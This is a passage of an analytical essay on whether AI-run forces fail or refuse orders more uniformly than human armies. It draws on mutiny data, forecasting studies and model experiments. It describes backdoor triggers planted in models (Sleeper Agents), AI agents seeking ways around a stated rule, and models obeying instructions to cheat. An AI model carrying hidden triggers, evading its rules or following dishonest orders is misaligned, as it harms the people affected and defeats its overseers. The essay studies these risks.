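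The study of Fermi questions provides a more controlled test. After giving their first answers, some copies saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice, while others revised after seeing only their own previous answer. The spread of answers within a team fell by 78% among copies that saw their teammates' answers, but nearly doubled among those that worked alone. Reading the other answers therefore made the copies agree. It didn't make them more accurate, since the errors shrank only slightly in both groups. (A software fault sometimes displayed a teammate's answer incorrectly, but leaving out the affected teams did not change the result for accuracy.)

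A small failure rate can become dangerous when copies influence one another. Suppose each of 1,000 identical copies has a 1% chance of breaking a rule when it acts alone, a 60% chance after reading that five others have broken it, and a 95% chance after reading that hundreds have. If the copies are isolated, about ten break the rule, and an engineer who tested them one at a time would record a 1% failure rate. If they share a message board, about ten break it at first, but the total then rises to about 600 and soon to about 980. In Granovetter's model, a cascade needs people with different thresholds, but among identical copies, random sampling can produce the first few rule-breakers.

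### Could a hidden trigger make every copy act at once?

Text that every copy reads can push the shared probability towards 1 even if nobody planned it. About a quarter of the players in Beaumaster and Schrater's games had received no hint, so the copies had no evidence about which convention those players followed. Most copies answered "A", the convention that came first in their instructions. Opus 5.5 did so 89% of the time, though this fell to 69% at the highest reasoning setting. The copies mostly still answered "A" when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels, so an arbitrary detail of the wording had decided what most of them did.

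Someone who controls a model's training could plant a trigger deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and every copy of such a model would carry it. But the researchers planted the trigger themselves and did not test a fleet of machines acting over days in different surroundings.

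A trigger would act like the shared shock in the example of the hundred battalions, but it could affect nearly the whole force. If it raised each machine's chance of refusing a ruler's order from 1% to 99%, about 990 of 1,000 machines would refuse when it appeared. A trigger could also make 990 machines obey an order they would normally refuse, such as an order to fire on civilians. Tests without the trigger would not reveal either danger, however many copies the tester used.

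A plain instruction can have much less effect. The agents in OpenAI's test were told to use only one specified flaw in their target program, but hundreds looked for ways around this rule. Their strong tendency to keep trying to pass the test may have outweighed the instruction. A planted instruction to obey one particular person might also fail in some contexts, and whoever planted it would struggle to test it in every context.

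A trigger also has to reach the machines. A date would reach every machine with a working clock at almost the same moment, while a phrase hidden in an order would affect only the machines that received the order. Using models from several companies would limit the damage from a trigger planted in one model, unless the companies had all built on a base model that contained the trigger.

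## How do the failure distributions of human and software-driven forces compare?

A proper comparison would require giving the same order to a hundred human units and a hundred machines, repeatedly. Nobody has done this with armed forces, but a few studies have measured how similar people's errors or attitudes are, how similar AI models' errors are, and how often people and models obey a dishonest instruction.

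### What researchers have measured

The figures that look most comparable come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events, taken from questions on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the model's probability. Errors correlated at 0.77 on average between pairs of models. The models' training data probably included some of the answers, but leaving out the suspect questions raised the average slightly, to 0.78.

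Spiro says that errors among people typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), a study of how averaging improves judgments. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), which seems to be an early draft of that study, contains results that point to a higher figure. For estimates of things such as distances and prices from nearly 1,400 people, the average of a whole group's answers had 37% less error than a typical member's answer. For about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, it had 21% less.

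These reductions in error allow a rough check of Spiro's range. The groups who made the estimates had about 35 members on average. If 35 equally good judges make errors with correlation ρ, the error of their average is √((1 + 34ρ)/35) times that of one judge. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging would remove 43% of the error. The actual reductions imply correlations of about 0.4 for the estimates and 0.6 for the economists, presumably because the same economic surprises catch most forecasters out. These figures are approximate because real judges are not equally good, but people's errors can evidently be more alike than Spiro's range suggests.

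Spiro's method also raises the figure for models. If two forecasters independently answer every question with a random probability between 30% and 70%, and half the events happen, their errors correlate at about 0.95 because both are measured against the same outcomes. So 0.77 can't be compared with a correlation between people's guesses about distances. A fair comparison would score individual people on the same 568 questions.

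People and models differ more clearly in how often they obey a dishonest instruction. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In one, the person or model receiving the instruction reported a die roll, and higher numbers earned more money. In another, they declared income, and the tax on it went to the Red Cross. People carried out 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four fairly old models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out 58% to 98%.

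This comparison of averages doesn't tell us whether the people who refused would have refused on the same occasions. The human average also depends heavily on the setting. Most people in these experiments refused to cheat, but at least 80% of the policemen at Józefów took part in murder when their comrades were doing the same.

Surveys of groups measure something closer to a correlation between soldiers. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* (Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks, 2017) illustrates a group effect with an example in which people are randomly assigned to rooms of different temperatures and asked to guess the temperature. People in the same room give similar guesses because they feel the same heat. The paper reports that the intraclass correlation is often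 below 0.05 for common measures such as well-being.

At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the average answer of a 100-soldier company varies as much as the average answer of 17 independent soldiers, so even this small correlation matters. But the measure compares groups at one time, so it would not rise if bad news made every company in an army equally unhappy, although a ruler would have good reason to worry.

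This evidence also concerns attitudes rather than actions. *Data from Bliese and Halverson (1996)*, in R Documentation, describes a widely used army dataset with 7,382 observations from 99 groups on cohesion, leadership, well-being and working hours. Soldiers with very different views of their officers may all obey them, and soldiers who privately agree may not act until somebody else does.

None of these studies measures refusal by armed forces. The forecasters had no reason to disobey anyone, and the people in the cheating experiments did not risk execution and had no comrades beside them. A study of refusal would also need a separate correlation for each level of an army. The statistical methods exist, since Bliese and colleagues mention a military study that allowed for five levels at once, but too few refused orders have been recorded.

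### A hundred units at three correlations

The correlation for refusal is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values: 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8. They are meant to cover a wide range and are not estimates for soldiers or machines. We again assume that a hundred units each refuse 5% of orders on average and share a refusal rate that changes from one occasion to the next. This rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1.

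| Assumed correlation | Equivalent number of independent units | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that 20 or more refuse | Chance that 50 or more refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 0.6% | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 0.05 (low) | 17 | 17% | 2.4% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.3 (middle) | 3 | 62% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 (high) | 1.2 | 89% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

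In every row, five units refuse on average. Going from independence to the low correlation makes unanimous obedience almost 30 times as likely and raises the frequency of a bad day for the ruler from once in ten million orders to about once in 40. So a claim that soldiers are "nearly" independent is not very reassuring to a ruler with a hundred units.

The chance that 20 or more units refuse is highest at the middle correlation. Because the average is fixed at five, refusals by nearly the whole force must be rarer than refusals by a quarter of it. A ruler who could not survive losing 20 units should slightly prefer the high correlation to the middle one, but a ruler who could survive losing 40 should prefer the middle one.

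If a crowd faces all hundred units and the correlation is 0.8, the whole force obeys nine orders out of ten, but at least half the units refuse about one order in 20.

The average refusal rate can matter more to a ruler than the correlation. Suppose that in a force of a hundred machines, an average of one refuses each order. Half of the machines can then refuse together on at most 2% of occasions, however strong the correlation, because anything more would push the average above one. This is no worse for the ruler than the human force in the third row. But at a correlation of 0.8, all hundred machines would obey about 98% of the time, including when ordered to kill civilians.

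### Are the famous collapses typical?

Much of the evidence that soldiers fail together comes from armies that historians study because those armies collapsed. Suppose that out of a hundred mutinies, five spread through most of an army and 95 stay within a unit or two. If historians write about all five large mutinies but only five of the small ones, half the mutinies they describe will be large, although only one in 20 of all the mutinies was.

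Counts that include quiet years give a better idea of what is normal. Escribà-Folch and colleagues found at least one mutiny in 276 of 8,087 country-years between 1948 and 2015, or 3.4%. The figure is probably low partly because in many of the other years soldiers received no order they badly wanted to refuse. Dworschak's data on campaigns against governments are more relevant to a ruler facing an uprising. Even in those data, about 78% of the campaign-years with data had no major defection.

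Armies also often survive desertion. Nearly 10% of Union soldiers deserted in the American Civil War, and their army won. Most French soldiers never joined the mutinies of 1917, even in the divisions affected. These examples suggest that many people can fail over months or years without bringing down the force, as long as they don't all leave at once.

Orders that soldiers or police carry out without incident leave few records. A police unit that disperses a crowd may write one line in a logbook, and historians have no reason to collect such lines. This makes it impossible to calculate a refusal rate per order, or to know how often one unit refused while neighbouring units obeyed.

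Historians' choice of subjects can make rare disasters look common, but it can't explain the Afghan army's collapse if soldiers fail independently. Suppose each of the army's seven corps had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given fortnight, independently of the others. The chance that at least six would collapse in the same fortnight is about one in 140 billion. If 200 countries had such an army for 80 years, the chance that it would ever happen is about one in 350,000. Yet six of the seven Afghan corps had collapsed by the time Ghani fled.

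A losing army's corps have a much higher chance of collapsing than 1%, but the war is a shared cause that raises the risk for all of them, so their failures are still not independent. Comparisons within one event, such as between the ships at the Nore that had heard the pardon and those that had not, are also less exposed to the problem, because they concern how failure spread after it started, not how likely it was to start.

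The evidence on software also overrepresents failures, because they attract more attention than successes. CrowdStrike's first four rules of the new type caused no trouble, and few people would have heard of them if the July file had worked too. Investigators examined OpenAI's agents because they had attacked another company. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by counting every trial, but a researcher can still choose questions that models are unusually likely to get wrong.

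### Six points of comparison

The table compares human and software-driven forces on six points. The entries on software rely on evidence from commercial fleets and experiments with AI models, since no army run mainly by software has faced a revolt.

| | People | Software-driven forces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate | Mutiny is rare, but so is refusal to kill civilians | Breakdowns can be very rare; refusal rates depend on the model and its instructions |
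| Correlation | High within units and in crises, but seldom complete across an army | Close to complete when all units meet the same fault or input, and otherwise often low |
| Speed | Hours to months | Minutes to hours |
| Warning signs | Usually present, but leaders miss or ignore them | Often none, though an overloaded service may slow down first |
| Number of people able to trigger the failure | One officer can start it, but others usually have to join | One person with access to updates or training may be enough |
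| Recovery | Slow and uncertain | Often quick, unless nobody can find or remove the fault |

The first point depends most on the kind of failure. An operator can test a machine thousands of times before using it and reject a version that breaks down too often, while no ruler can test a battalion's willingness to shoot a crowd this way. But a test measures refusals only in the situations the tester thought of, and the ruler who ordered the test would consider a very obedient machine a success.

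Human and software-driven forces differ less in how correlated their failures are than the usual argument suggests. Human units share pay, commanders and news, and in a crisis they watch each other. But they usually differ in some way that limits how many fail together, as when the French cavalry had suffered lighter losses than other units. Machines running the same program may have no such difference when they all receive the same order.

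Human and software-driven forces differ more clearly in how fast they fail, although the ranges overlap. Ben Ali lost control of his security forces in less than four hours, and Waymo's cars handled San Francisco's blackout for about five hours before serious trouble began. But CrowdStrike's file disabled millions of computers in 78 minutes. A commander can't replace a general or offer a pardon in that time, so he would need to have a response already prepared.

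Conditions that make mutiny more likely are often visible well beforehand. In Escribà-Folch and colleagues' full model, a civil war multiplies the odds of a mutiny by about 1.9, and mass protests multiply them by about 2.2. Slower economic growth also goes with more mutinies, though this result is weaker. A country with a 3% risk of mutiny in a given year would have a risk of about 11% if it had both a civil war and mass protests, so a warning based on them would still be wrong almost nine times out of ten.

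Software gives no warning of this kind when the fault is an unused line of code or a hidden trigger. An engineer can, in principle, inspect a program more thoroughly than a general can inspect his soldiers' thoughts, but CrowdStrike's engineers missed a flaw for nearly five months. Reading an AI model's written reasoning may help. METR could follow the OpenAI agents' plans in their transcripts, although it did so after the attack.

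The number of people able to trigger a failure matters most when someone wants the failure to happen. Colonel Tarhouni needed two other commanders to join him before Ben Ali fled, and each could have refused. An engineer who plants a trigger in a model needs no agreement from the machines that run it. Similarly, a ruler who wants a hundred battalions to obey an order to kill civilians has to find willing commanders, but he might need only a few technicians to change a rule in every machine.

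Machines usually recover faster, as Starlink's terminals did. But the people who make and regulate a fleet may keep it switched off for months, as happened in Wuhan, and some faults, such as a planted trigger, may resist repair. Human armies can also recover through negotiation, which can't fix a broken navigation system. Pétain, for example, promised his soldiers an end to hopeless attacks. If the failure is a massacre, recovery can only prevent another.

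### Whose refusal protects civilians?

Scharre's case for human variety is most convincing for the targeting mistakes he was writing about, which happen too quickly for one person's mistake to spread to others. The economists' forecasts and the students' programs show that people also share errors, but taking a majority vote among the students' programs still removed most of their errors. An army that replaced its gunners with copies of one model would probably lose some of the protection that variety gives, though how much would depend on how often all the copies met the same misleading target.

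Critics of autonomous weapons often treat the human soldier as a safeguard for civilians. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon without moral judgment could not resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians.

Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that these critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, when real soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry and make mistakes as a result. Compassion can't stop a soldier from mistaking a civilian for a combatant, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion also does little when the person firing is 50 miles away. When the killing is deliberate, he thinks soldiers seem far more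 likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

The evidence from Józefów and Krucha supports Heller on this last point. His own evidence is weaker, because he infers the point from the large number of civilians murdered in wars. We can't infer from that number what share of illegal orders soldiers obey, because it includes killings that nobody ordered and because refusals are harder to count than murders. A refused order may leave no record, and an order that a general never gave because he expected refusal leaves none.

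Heller proposes that designers could build rules of war into a weapon so that it never attacks anyone it identifies as a civilian, even when a commander orders it to. If every machine followed such a rule, all of them would refuse together, which individual conscience failed to bring about at Józefów, and the ruler could not pass the job to a more willing unit.

Soldiers can protect civilians by refusing orders together, which is also the best argument against keeping soldiers varied for civilians' sake. Sibille's separate refusal kept his own company from killing, but separate refusals do little for a single crowd. In Egypt and Bangladesh, protesters were protected from the army because it held back as a body. On this view, correlated refusal protects civilians for the same reason it endangers the ruler. A force of obedient machines would remove that protection, along with the fear of mass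 refusal that sometimes keeps a ruler from ordering force against civilians.

Whether machines remove the protection or strengthen it depends largely on who controls their rules. Heller stresses that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules people gave it. He cites a proposal to require special permission from two key-holders to change the permanent rules. That would stop a single rogue officer, but a ruler who had appointed both key-holders could probably have a rule removed. To make a human army equally obedient, he would have to win over, frighten or replace a large number of officers.

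The rule would also have to work in the situations that matter. In the cheating experiments, an explicit ban on the particular lie reduced the models' compliance much more than a general reminder about honesty, and the ban worked best when it was in the user's own instructions. A ruler who wrote those instructions could leave the ban out. Even a rule he couldn't change would work only if the machines recognised civilians. If the shared model mistook a crowd of protesters for armed rebels, the rule would not apply, and all hundred machines might fire.
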